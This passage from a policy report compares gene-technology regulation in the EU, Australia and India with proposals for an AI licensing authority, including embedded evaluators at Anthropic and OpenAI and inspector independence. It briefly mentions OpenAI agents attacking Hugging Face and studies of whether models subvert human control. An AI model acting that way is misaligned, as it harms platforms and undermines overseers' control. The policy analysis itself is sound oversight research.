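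In May 2012 the chair of EFSA's management board, Diána Bánáti, took a senior job at ILSI's European branch, and EFSA asked her to resign. That month the European Parliament postponed its approval of EFSA's accounts, partly over conflicts of interest. In October the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, concluded that none of the four EU agencies it examined managed such conflicts adequately, although EFSA and the medicines agency had the most developed policies.

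EFSA had already begun to tighten its rules, and it did so again in 2017. Scientists who have worked or consulted for a company in a panel's field now have to wait two years before they can join that panel. Private money may make up no more than a quarter of the research budget that a member manages in that field. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found industry links among more than half of EFSA's panel members in 2013 and 46% in 2017. The group defined a link more broadly than EFSA did, so these figures show how close the panels were to industry, not how many members broke the rules.

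EFSA replied that strict rules shrink the pool of experts. European governments encourage university scientists to work with companies, and often require industry partnership for research funding, so a ban on every link would exclude many of the most active scientists. This is a reasonable argument for letting these scientists supply knowledge, but a weaker one for letting them judge. EFSA can already separate the two roles by inviting a conflicted scientist as a "hearing expert", who answers the panel's questions but does not draft or vote on the opinion.

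The EU passed a transparency law covering the studies EFSA relies on in 2019, after a petition by more than a million Europeans about the weedkiller glyphosate. The law has applied since March 2021. Companies and the laboratories that carry out their studies must now notify EFSA before each study begins. EFSA publishes the studies in an application early in its assessment, apart from details it accepts as confidential, and asks whether anyone knows of other relevant evidence. In exceptional cases the European Commission can ask EFSA to commission its own study.

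Advance notice of planned tests makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result. If a test gives a falsely reassuring result one time in five, a company that runs it five times and submits only the best result has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one falsely reassuring result to submit. A regulator who knows that the company planned five tests can ask about the other four.

### What the conflict-of-interest studies found

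In 2016 Thomas Guillemaud, Eric Lombaert and Denis Bourguet, of France's public agricultural research institute, published a study of 672 articles on insect-resistant crops that make a bacterial toxin. The articles examined how well the crops killed pests or how soon pests would evolve resistance. The researchers counted a conflict of interest if an author worked for a company that sold such crops, or if the company had paid for some of the work. They found that 40% of the articles had a conflict, and that these reached results favourable to the company 1.5 times as often as the rest.

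The association could arise in several ways. Company-funded scientists might design less demanding tests or interpret ambiguous results in the company's favor. Companies might also pay mainly for research on questions they expect to go well, having already screened out the varieties that fail. Guillemaud and colleagues suggested that some authors might add a company scientist or declare company funding only after seeing good results. An observational study cannot separate these explanations. This one could also detect only ties disclosed in the articles, so some authors counted as independent may have consulted for a company, which would tend to make the measured difference too small.

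Company-linked studies, taken together, will make a crop look better than it deserves, whether the cause is biased analysis or the choice of questions. A regulator is entitled to give these studies less weight and ask for research on the questions they left out, without accusing any scientist of dishonesty.

Sheldon Krimsky, who studied the ethics of science at Tufts University, and Tim Schwab searched for patents, company research grants and similar ties among the 20 members of the US National Academies committee that published the 2016 review of modified crops. They reported in 2017 that six members had at least one financial conflict that the committee's report did not disclose. They also pointed out that biotechnology companies had given money to the Academies. The Academies answered that they had followed their own conflict policy, which is narrower. Schwab also had an interest in the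 issue, because he worked for Food & Water Watch, a group that campaigns against modified crops.

Krimsky and Schwab measured ties but not whether those ties changed the review's findings. They studied one committee and had no conflict-free committee to compare with it. The review's findings on resistant weeds were unwelcome to companies selling herbicide-tolerant seed, but its reassuring findings about food safety still deserve some extra scrutiny. Disclosure of the ties would have let readers decide how much.

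### Where AI expertise sits

Gene technology regulators could recruit advisers from universities and public laboratories, which had developed many of the techniques. In Australia, a university developed the genetically modified banana, and a government agency developed the genetically modified pea that was later abandoned. An AI authority would have fewer places to recruit from, because only a few companies train frontier models. The most useful evidence about those models is also in the companies' internal records.

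METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows how much such assessments depend on access to a company's staff and data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that the models' abilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving around twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

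This kind of evaluation gives a company many ways to influence its evaluators, even if it doesn't mean to. It can offer them jobs, and it may want to buy their organisation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down and later became one of OpenAI's assessors. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but a regulator could not rely on every evaluator to do the same.

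### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works within an AI company, with access meant to resemble an employee's. The arrangement spread quickly in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders in.

In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic itself pays for the work, but admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the biggest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore depends on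 the company it evaluates for both income and a tool its staff rely on.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes better safeguards. It lists independence among evaluators' needs and says they should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Six people from METR received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as colleagues. METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic gave up any veto over them but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models.

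The first published results came under looser terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The work had begun in August, two months before the announcement, which may explain the looser terms. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

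In November, OpenAI named METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and Transluce study how AI models misbehave. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz sees its role as close to contract work.

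Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may request redactions, including of evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

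Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that started in December. Transluce staff can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and review OpenAI's tests for deception. OpenAI approves each person beforehand and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused, but nothing about models that OpenAI has not released. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings.

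| Question | Australia's gene scheme | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The government, with some company fees planned | Nobody pays METR; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Nobody pays Transluce; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who chooses the experts? | The minister, with the agreement of most states and territories | Anthropic chose the organisation | OpenAI chose the organisation and approves its staff |
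| Who publishes? | The Regulator publishes its plan and reasons, and the committee its advice | METR, without a company veto | Transluce, but only about released models |
| Who decides what stays secret? | The Regulator, when an applicant asks | Anthropic, in preset categories under the October terms | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information |
| What can follow from a bad finding? | Refusal, conditions, suspension or cancellation | Public criticism | Public criticism and a report to a board committee |

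Refusing payment protects METR and Transluce from the most obvious pressure, but both still need the company's permission to return. An evaluator that upsets the company may get a smaller project next time, much as the anonymous maize scientists feared. By contrast, the law will set the planned fees for Australia's gene regulator, so applicants will not negotiate what they owe. An AI authority could collect a levy from every frontier developer and choose and assign the evaluators itself, so that no developer could reward or punish its own evaluator. Anthropic says it would prefer this kind of pooled funding.

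An Australian applicant can ask the Regulator to treat trade secrets as confidential, but the Regulator decides and can refuse if the public interest in disclosure is greater. Anthropic had a serious reason for redacting METR's report, because publishing a method that speeds up AI development could increase the danger METR was measuring. That is a good argument for withholding the evidence from the public, but not for letting the company decide what to withhold. An authority could show the full file to a few vetted scientists with no stake in the company and publish their opinion on whether the evidence supported the evaluator's conclusion.

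OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models has a worse effect, because the public learns least from inspectors about the systems that only inspectors can see. Outsiders can eventually test a released model themselves, but a theft or loss of control can do serious damage before release. American scientists had a similar problem with unreleased seed.

Access falls short of the original promise. Transluce says its terms are not comparable to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded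 evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's project, and that Nightingale researchers thought Apollo might now be unable to reach a definite finding.

An Australian licence holder cannot negotiate inspection in this way, because every licence lets the Regulator's staff enter the premises, and supplying false information is an offence. An AI licence could similarly let inspectors interview any employee in private and see internal records relevant to safety. It could also require advance notice of studies, as the EU does, at least for the safety tests that a developer intends to rely on. A laboratory that runs thousands of small experiments a day could not sensibly announce each one.

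Voluntary access has nevertheless produced some independent criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR could only publish its view, whereas a regulator with licensing powers could have made Anthropic act on it.

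### Inspectors who stay too long

Australia may go further than the companies have. In October 2026 a bipartisan parliamentary committee recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Government-appointed experts would not depend on a company's goodwill for their access.

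Evaluators could still lose their independence. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, and those examiners have not always stayed independent. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to bankers and were slow to challenge them. One person told him that, within three weeks of starting the job, they had seen capture set in. These examiners had legal powers and public salaries, but they spent their days among the bankers and depended on them for information.

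An AI authority could move its inspectors between companies every year or two, and have colleagues who had never worked at the company review their conclusions. It would need a waiting period for people joining from a frontier developer and another for those leaving to work at one. The second would be expensive, because the authority would probably have to pay former staff while they waited. A long unpaid ban would put off the people it most needs. It could keep the periods short for most staff and apply the strictest rules only to those who decide on licences. Scientists with company ties could then still explain how a model works, as EFSA's hearing experts do, without deciding whether the company may release it.

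## Public consultation, political decisions and trust

Independent experts can tell a government whether a modified crop is likely to harm anyone, but not whether people want it. Australia invites the public to comment on every release of a GMO into the environment, but its Regulator can act only on comments about health and the environment. People who object on other grounds, such as lost export markets, have to take their case to politicians. Several state governments agreed with them and banned crops that the Regulator had approved.

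### Commenting on a release

The Gene Technology Act gives the public at least 30 days to comment on a draft risk plan, or 50 if the Regulator thinks the release may pose a significant risk. The Regulator writes to people with a known interest and advertises in national, state and regional newspapers, according to BioSpectrum. Many drafts attract little attention, as the one for the purple tomato did, but the one for a mosquito drew much more.

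Oxitec Australia, part of a US-owned biotechnology group, applied to release modified *Aedes aegypti*, a mosquito species that spreads dengue, in Queensland. According to OGTR's *Questions & Answers on licence application DIR 207* (2025), the company would import dried eggs and add water at each release site, and only males would survive. They would mate with wild females and father only sons, so each generation would contain fewer females. Male mosquitoes do not bite, and the modified insects would disappear within ten generations after releases stopped.

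The draft plan for the modified mosquitoes rated the risk as negligible. Officials told the public that they would not consider the danger from wild mosquitoes, whether the modified ones would reduce the population, or effects on trade. They also had to explain that the insects would not deliver vaccines, because people were claiming online that they would. OGTR's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Plan (Consultation Version)* (2023), the draft for the modified banana, carried a similar notice that marketing, trade, food safety and labelling were matters for other agencies.

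The mosquito consultation lasted 55 days, until 7 July 2025. OGTR's *Consultation on the commercial release of a genetically modified (GM) mosquito strain* (2025) records some support, along with fears about health and the environment, doubts about whether the technology would work or was needed, and worries about its effect on existing dengue control. That control includes releasing mosquitoes that carry *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them less able to pass on the virus. The assessors considered whether Oxitec's insects would weaken this control. They could not consider whether a region that already had *Wolbachia* needed another mosquito, though that seems a sensible question for a resident to ask. Opponents also petitioned Queensland's parliament to block the release. In *3 reasons why the release of GM mosquitoes in Queensland is risky* (2025), Stott-Ross, a University of Melbourne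 scientist, thought harm to people's health unlikely but still found legitimate reasons for concern.

Oxitec then withdrew its application, and the Regulator made no decision. The Regulator normally answers comments in an appendix to the final risk plan. This application never got a final plan, so the people who had commented received a few lines on a web page. AI developers will often withdraw or replace a model before a review ends, so an AI authority should publish its replies to comments whatever happens to the application.

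A month of public comment would delay an AI authority relatively little. At the pace METR measured, the length of task that frontier models can complete grows by about a fifth in a month. The larger difficulty is that a draft assessment could not explain in detail how a model helps an attacker, so the public would comment on a summary. The authority might get better comments on its general standards, which it could publish in full, than on individual models. Australia may also consult more selectively on gene technology in future, as its Department of Health has proposed dropping the legal distinction between contained work and release and basing the amount of consultation on each licence's risk.

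### The ethics and community committee

The Ethics and Community Consultative Committee handles ethical and social concerns. Its eight members and two expert advisers have backgrounds in fields such as law, ethics, risk communication and community consultation. According to OGTR's *Gene Technology Ethics and Community Consultative Committee (GTECCC)*, the Regulator or the ministers can ask for its advice on subjects including ethical issues, codes of practice, and how to consult the public and communicate risk when somebody applies for a release. The committee advises only on request, so it cannot consider the mosquito on its own initiative.

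When the committee began work in 2008, officials expected it to meet two or three times a year. Yusoff counted 18 meetings, and GTECCC's *Meeting of 25 February 2025 Communiqué* (2025) covers the twenty-first, so the committee has met little more than once a year on average. At that meeting the members mainly discussed a guide for people who communicate about gene technology, and decided it should put more emphasis on listening. They also heard an overview of public interest in the mosquito application, but the communiqué records no advice on it. The public consultation was less than three months away, so this would have been a good time to ask the committee what worried people and how to respond.

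The committee has also published ethical principles for scientists and papers on environmental ethics and new technologies. These are useful but rarely bear on a pending decision. The separation of science from community concerns, which Yusoff admires, has protected the science but left the people responsible for ethics with very little influence. The minister appointed a new committee for three years in December 2025 (OGTR, 2026), and nothing in the law prevents the Regulator from asking it harder questions.

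### Canola and the state bans

In 2003 the Regulator approved two herbicide-tolerant canolas, one from Bayer and one from Monsanto, for commercial planting. Canola is an oilseed crop that Australia exports in large quantities, and many growers worried more about their customers than about safety. Some importing countries were wary of modified grain, and Australian grain handlers had not yet shown they could keep modified and ordinary canola apart.

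The Regulator could not consider any of this, but the scheme let the states act. *Genetically modified crops*, a history published by South Australia's primary industries department (PIRSA), explains that in 2003 the council of federal and state ministers issued a policy principle under the Gene Technology Act. It let states designate areas where farmers could or could not grow modified crops, but only for marketing reasons. Most states used it.

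| State | Ban began | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 2003 | Allowed canola in March 2008 and ended its remaining ban in 2021 |
| Victoria | 2004 | Lifted the ban in 2008 |
| Western Australia | About 2004 | Lifted the ban on canola by 2010 |
| South Australia | 2004 | Lifted the ban in 2020, except on Kangaroo Island |
| Tasmania | 2004 | Has kept the ban until at least November 2029 |

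New South Wales had the best way of ending its ban. *GM canola*, by the state's agriculture department (NSW DPIRD), describes a 2007 review that received 1,365 submissions. The government then changed the law to let an industry apply to grow a particular crop if it showed it was ready to manage the crop and meet buyers' requirements. An expert committee checked the canola industry's application, and the minister approved it about three months after the law changed.

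South Australia renewed its ban on GM food crops in 2008, 2014 and 2017. A new government then asked the economist Kym Anderson whether it was worth keeping. Anderson (2019), in *Independent Review of the South Australian GM Food Crop Moratorium*, found that non-GM canola earned a premium averaging $32 a tonne, or about 6%, at the port of Kwinana in Western Australia. Farmers there earned it even though the state allowed GM canola, because grain handlers kept the two kinds apart. South Australia sent 72% of its canola exports to the EU, only one to three percentage points more than the two biggest exporting states, and its grain prices were no higher than its neighbours'. The possible exception was Kangaroo Island, whose growers reported selling GM-free grain at high prices in Japan.

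*Genetic Modification for Agriculture*, a review of Australia's rules, estimates that South Australia's ban on genetically modified crops cost $33 million between 2004 and 2018. That is about $230 a year for each of the state's 9,400 farms, although canola growers must have borne most of it. The ban also stopped trucks and trains from carrying modified seed through the state to farmers in Western Australia, who had no vote on it.

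The ban was reasonable at first, when nobody knew whether the grain industry could keep GM and non-GM crops separate, but it became hard to defend once other states showed that it could. In 2017 the Productivity Commission, the federal government's independent economic adviser, found no economic or safety case for such bans, according to Grain Central's *Productivity report calls for scrapping of GM ban, cuts to ag regulation* (2017). South Australia's upper house still blocked an attempt to lift the ban in 2019. The next year, Parliament passed a bill that gave local councils one chance to apply to stay GM-free. Eleven of the 68 councils applied, and the minister refused them all after an advisory committee found that none had enough evidence about markets.

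Tasmania still sees its ban as part of its brand. In Tasmanian Beekeepers Association (2026), honey producers argue that GMO-free status is a simple message that buyers in Japan and Germany understand, and that caveats lose them sales. They add that producers and exporters, not regulators, would bear the losses if confidence fell. The association reports what its members have heard from customers and does not measure a premium, but a brand can have value that grain prices do not show. The state loosened its policy slightly in April 2026, when it allowed organisms made by unguided gene editing, which the rest of Australia had already accepted, but it kept the ban itself (Tasmanian Government, 2026). The *Tasmanian Gene Technology Policy*, from the state's environment department (NRE Tas), also provides for regular reports on technology, markets and consumers, which can trigger an early review.

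Critics of modified crops have proposed a simpler solution, letting the Regulator consider market effects. During the scheme's first review, in 2006, the reviewers asked supporters how the Regulator could use these effects to decide a particular application, and nobody offered a workable example. Markets also change faster than licences do. Buyers who reject a crop this year may accept it in five years, while a judgement about whether it is toxic should last much longer.

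### Europe's deadlocked votes

The EU involves politicians in every authorisation, because member states vote on each decision that the European Commission proposes. Approving or rejecting a proposal takes a qualified majority, which now means at least 55% of the member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Member states have almost never reached a qualified majority either way on a modified crop, so the decision goes back to the Commission, which usually approves the product.

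Governments can therefore vote against a crop or abstain, knowing that the Commission will take the blame. The Commission complained in 2015 that a procedure meant for exceptional cases had become the normal one. Approving an unpopular crop without the support of any elected government is a poor way to earn public trust, even when the science is good.

The deadlock began with a moratorium, during which the EU authorised no new genetically modified crops from October 1998 to May 2004. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified products and tracing them through the food chain. The EU adopted those rules in 2003, and the next year the Commission approved imports of a modified sweetcorn. The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel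 found in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. The moratorium was bad administration, but it got consumers a labelling law that they had wanted and that risk assessors had no reason to demand.

The EU's procedure for approving crops produced an odd result in February 2014, when governments voted on whether to let farmers grow a maize called 1507. The EU's scientists had given favourable opinions, but 19 of the 28 governments opposed growing the maize, five supported it and four, including Germany, abstained. Votes were weighted by country, so the 19 fell short of the majority they needed to reject it. The rules left the Commission to approve a crop that two-thirds of the governments opposed, and it put off doing so. Another vote in 2017 also failed to produce the required majority for or against.

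The 2015 directive that lets member states ban the growing of authorised crops on their territory was meant to end the deadlock. A country could cite town planning, farm policy, social and economic effects or similar reasons, as long as these did not contradict the EU's assessment of environmental risk. Seventeen countries opted out completely that year, and so did parts of Belgium and the United Kingdom. Supporters had hoped that governments able to ban crops at home would stop blocking authorisations for the rest of the EU. The votes remained deadlocked, partly because the opt-out covers only farming, and most applications are for imported food and animal feed. The Commission proposed a similar opt-out for imports, but the European Parliament rejected it by a large majority, since it would have broken up the EU's single market.

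An opt-out is even less useful for frontier AI than for modified maize, which a country can at least keep out of its fields. Refusing to license a model does not protect a country from cyberattacks launched with that model.

### India's aubergine and mustard

India gave the decision to a minister, who openly disagreed with the scientific committee. In October 2009 the committee cleared an aubergine with a bacterial gene that kills a common caterpillar pest, which would have been the country's first genetically modified food crop. Jairam Ramesh, the environment minister, held public meetings in seven cities, and about 8,000 people came. In February 2010 he halted the release until independent studies established that the crop was safe, citing disagreement among scientists, opposition from state governments and public distrust.

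This consultation clearly affected the outcome, unlike the one on the Australian mosquito. Ramesh also put his name to the decision and gave detailed reasons. The weakness was that nobody defined which studies would be enough to end the halt or who would judge them, so it could continue indefinitely. Bangladesh approved the same kind of aubergine in 2013, and a randomised trial there later found that farmers who grew it used much less insecticide and harvested more.

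A modified mustard from the University of Delhi went through the committee twice. The government approved its environmental release in October 2022, and campaigners challenged the approval in the Supreme Court, where they had been fighting modified crops since 2005. In July 2024 one judge struck the approval down and the other upheld it, so the case went to a larger bench. Both judges agreed that the government should write a national policy on modified crops after consulting the states and other interested groups. If a law does not make clear what ministers may take into account, judges end up deciding that case by case, years after the product was ready.

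### What raises trust

*Community attitudes towards gene technology* (Donnelly, Cormick and Jobson, 2024) reports the 2024 round of the Australian regulator's regular poll of attitudes, which surveyed 1,213 Australians online in April and May and weighted the answers to match the population. It found that 38% supported genetic modification in general, 20% opposed it and 37% had no strong view. A larger share, 69%, trusted the information the regulator gave about risks and benefits, down from 74% in 2021 but up from 60% in 2019.

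Those figures are good for a public body, but consultation is unlikely to explain them. Only 31% of people could correctly identify the OGTR as responsible for regulating genetic modification, and far fewer would have read a risk plan. Support for modified food and drink fell from 73% in 2007 to 49% in 2015, rose to 60% in 2021 and fell again to 53% in 2024. The Regulator consulted on every release throughout that period, so consultation cannot account for such large swings. Donnelly and colleagues link the high scores of 2021 to the COVID-19 pandemic and think attitudes have since returned to roughly where they were in 2019.

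The evidence better fits the idea that people support the technology when they benefit from it. Among farmers who earned most of their income from the land, 64% supported genetic modification, twice the share among people with no farm income. People were also somewhat more willing to accept genetic modification for medicines than for food. A survey of more than 13,000 people in 13 countries likewise found less enthusiasm for farm technologies than for health ones, according to Seed World's *New Report Highlights Trust Gap in Agricultural Innovation* (2026). Bayer, which sells modified seed, co-sponsored that survey through its investment arm, but it had no obvious reason to invent a result unflattering to its own crops.

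Survey wording can change the answers a great deal. Donnelly and colleagues mention another 2024 study, the Edelman Trust Barometer, in which 57% of people rejected modified food after questions that drew attention to their worries. In Donnelly and colleagues' own survey, by contrast, moderate opponents became more supportive as they learned about benefits from the questions. Comparing a survey with its own earlier rounds is therefore safer than comparing it with a different survey.

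Europeans have been more hostile. Of roughly 26,000 people surveyed in a 2010 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, 23% agreed that governments should encourage modified food and 61% disagreed. Most of the same people approved of gene therapy. When another Eurobarometer in 2019 asked people to pick their main worries about food from a list, only 27% chose modified ingredients, well behind antibiotic residues and pesticides. This does not show that people had come to like modified food, because they were choosing only their main worries and few modified foods were on sale in Europe.

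Britain made the most ambitious attempt to consult the public on genetically modified crops. In summer 2003, the government funded a national debate called GM Nation?, with about 675 meetings and 37,000 completed feedback forms. More than half of the respondents said they never wanted the crops grown in Britain. The organisers also recruited 77 ordinary people who had not shown any particular interest in the issue, and brought them together twice, two weeks apart. As they learned more, they became readier to accept some benefits, such as new medicines, but also more worried about the risks. Many participants doubted that the government would listen to them.

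Researchers at the University of East Anglia surveyed a representative sample of 1,363 people at about the same time and found that 36% opposed modified food, 13% supported it and 39% had no view either way. The public was therefore sceptical but much less hostile than the people who had chosen to take part in the debate. The debate also ended three months before the results of the farm-scale trials came out, so people argued about the crops without the best evidence on them.

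GM Nation? did not raise support for genetically modified crops, and a government that consults the public to win people over will probably be disappointed. The debate did show what people objected to, including the companies' power and the lack of any benefit to shoppers, and those objections would not have appeared in a risk assessment.

Giving people a choice may do more for public trust than consulting them. In February 1996 two British supermarkets began selling tomato paste made from genetically modified tomatoes. The cans were clearly labelled and cost less than ordinary paste, and shoppers bought about 1.8 million of them. Later that year American soya arrived with modified and ordinary beans mixed together, and it went into processed food that was hard to avoid. By 1999 public opinion had turned against modified food enough that the supermarkets withdrew the paste. Food scandals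 had also damaged trust. In March 1996 ministers admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of assurances that beef was safe. It is impossible to say how much each event contributed, but the paste sold well when people could choose it and see a reason to buy it.

Better evidence on labels comes from the American state of Vermont, which briefly made them compulsory in 2016. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared surveys from Vermont and the rest of the country before and after the change, and reported in 2018 that opposition to genetically modified food fell by 19% in Vermont relative to elsewhere. The industry had long warned that labels would frighten people. Two places and one short-lived law are a small basis for a general rule, but the result suggests that people fear a product less when they can avoid it.

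### Public opinion on AI

People are already wary of AI, especially in Australia. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In Australia, 36% were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 46% across all the countries, and 30% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, the lowest share in any country surveyed. About three-quarters of Australians wanted regulation, and only 30% thought existing laws were adequate.

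Trust was higher in emerging economies (57%) than in rich ones (39%). Similarly, ISAAA's *Global Survey Reveals Public Sentiment Towards Transformative Technologies in Health and Agriculture* (2025) reports that, in the Bayer-backed survey, people in middle-income countries such as China and Nigeria were more optimistic about science as a whole than people in the West. People who expect a technology to improve their lives seem readier to trust it.

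AI differs from modified food, though, because many people find it useful enough to use despite not trusting it. Half of the Australians in Gillespie's survey used it regularly. Labels are also less helpful for AI. They let shoppers avoid modified food, but somebody who never uses a chatbot can still lose a job to one or have personal data stolen with its help. People depend more on the regulator when they cannot opt out.

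The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in the United Kingdom in late 2024. Laws and regulation would make 72% of respondents more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk. An AI safety institute without legal powers could not stop a product's use.

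Whether people would trust such a body is less certain. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, while 37% trusted the United States to do so. In the United States, 44% trusted their government to do so and 47% did not. These results modestly support national AI authorities outside the United States, since most leading developers are American and people abroad would prefer not to rely on American regulators alone.

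An AI authority should be careful about treating a consultation as a measure of public opinion. South Australia's canola review received 216 submissions, of which 150 were nearly identical half-page statements from a campaign website. Those were easy to spot, but a campaign could now use AI to write thousands of submissions that all look different. The authority should read submissions for facts and arguments and never count them. To learn what the public thinks, it could give a randomly chosen group time and evidence to consider the issue, and also run a representative survey. The two parts of Britain's 2003 consultation that worked best took roughly this form.

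### A narrow remit with a separate forum

Australia has so far followed the narrow model in its gene law, and it could give its AI safety regulator a similarly limited job. The plan for the regulator that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in November 2026 covered reports of security breaches and independent evaluation of frontier models. Albanese also called social licence, or broad public acceptance, "absolutely critical". But The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) describes a public backlash largely about other issues, including the ethics of AI companies, the environmental impact of their data centres, and whether Australia will weaken copyright law so that developers can train models on books and songs.

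The best argument for keeping issues such as copyright out of licensing is that they mostly do not depend on which model a company wants to release. Parliament can decide once for every model whether developers must pay authors, but the authority has to assess each model's risk of helping someone attack a hospital. Reconsidering copyright in every application would be slow and repetitive, and a developer could delay a difficult safety finding by arguing about royalties.

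A narrow remit also prevents bargaining over safety. If a regulator can consider jobs, developers will argue that it should approve a model with a serious security flaw because the model would create thousands of them. Elected politicians are better placed to decide who gains and loses from a technology, and voters can remove them if they decide badly.

This works only if the separate forum is a real one. The parliamentary inquiry that called for independent experts inside AI companies also urged the government in October 2026 to ensure that creators keep control of their work and are paid for it. The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026) reports a complaint from David Pocock, an independent senator, that an adviser in the prime minister's office had marked up the recommendations before their release. The inquiry's leaders, one from each main party,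 insisted that it was working independently. But even an independent inquiry can only make recommendations, and it ends once it has reported. People whose objections the safety regulator has ruled out of scope need a permanent forum where someone has a duty to answer them.

### A broad remit

A broad remit would let one authority consider jobs, rights and copyright as well as safety. The strongest argument for it is the state bans on modified canola. The Regulator could not attach conditions to protect canola markets, so the problem passed to state governments, whose main tool was a ban on the whole crop. A regulator with the power to protect markets might have required growers and grain handlers to keep modified canola separate, and let planting go ahead several years earlier. Similarly, an AI authority could approve a model on safety grounds, and a parliament angry about job losses could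 then ban a whole category of useful products.

A broad AI authority would also need only one set of inspectors. A developer's training records can help them find both dangerous material and copyrighted books, and they can test a model's behaviour for discrimination as well as deception. Separate agencies would each have to fight for the same access, and the weaker ones might not get it. Members of the public do not sort their worries into legal categories, and they may reasonably conclude that a consultation is a sham if most of them are told that their concern is somebody else's responsibility.

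Norway's 1993 gene technology law requires regulators to consider whether a GMO is useful to society, ethically acceptable and consistent with sustainable development, as well as safe. The government has approved very little beyond some modified carnations. Norwegians may be content with that, but the criteria are so vague that applicants cannot easily predict decisions. Reviewers of Australia's scheme found the same problem in 2006, when nobody could say how market effects should count in a decision. An AI authority that had to weigh employment against security would face this problem with every model, and would probably leave much of the weighing unexplained.

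The narrow remit seems better for licences, provided other agencies can use the evidence the safety authority collects. The authority could pass training records to a copyright tribunal or a discrimination regulator under strict confidentiality rules. This would answer the argument about inspectors without making one official judge everything.

Politicians should still be able to restrict a model that the authority considers safe, as Australian states did with GM canola, but not to allow one that it considers dangerous. The states had no power to do that either. New South Wales is the best guide to how to use the power to restrict. Its law listed what the industry had to show, let it apply for approval and had an expert committee review applications before the minister decided. A minister who restricts an AI model to protect jobs or copyright could likewise publish the reasons, state what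 would end the restriction and set an expiry date. That date should be months away, because a ban renewed for years at a time, as South Australia's was, would outlast several generations of models.

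## Monitoring, incident reports and liability after approval

A regulator that attaches conditions to a licence has to check whether the holder follows them. Australia's Regulator relies mostly on holders to report their own mistakes, and uses inspections to look for those they miss or conceal.

### After an Australian licence

Every licence holder must tell the Regulator about breaches of licence conditions, unintended effects and new information about risk. Many licences also set deadlines for reporting. Grasslanz, a company testing modified white clover, had seven days to tell the Regulator's office whenever it cleaned or replanted a trial site. Biosafety committees also report to the office every year.

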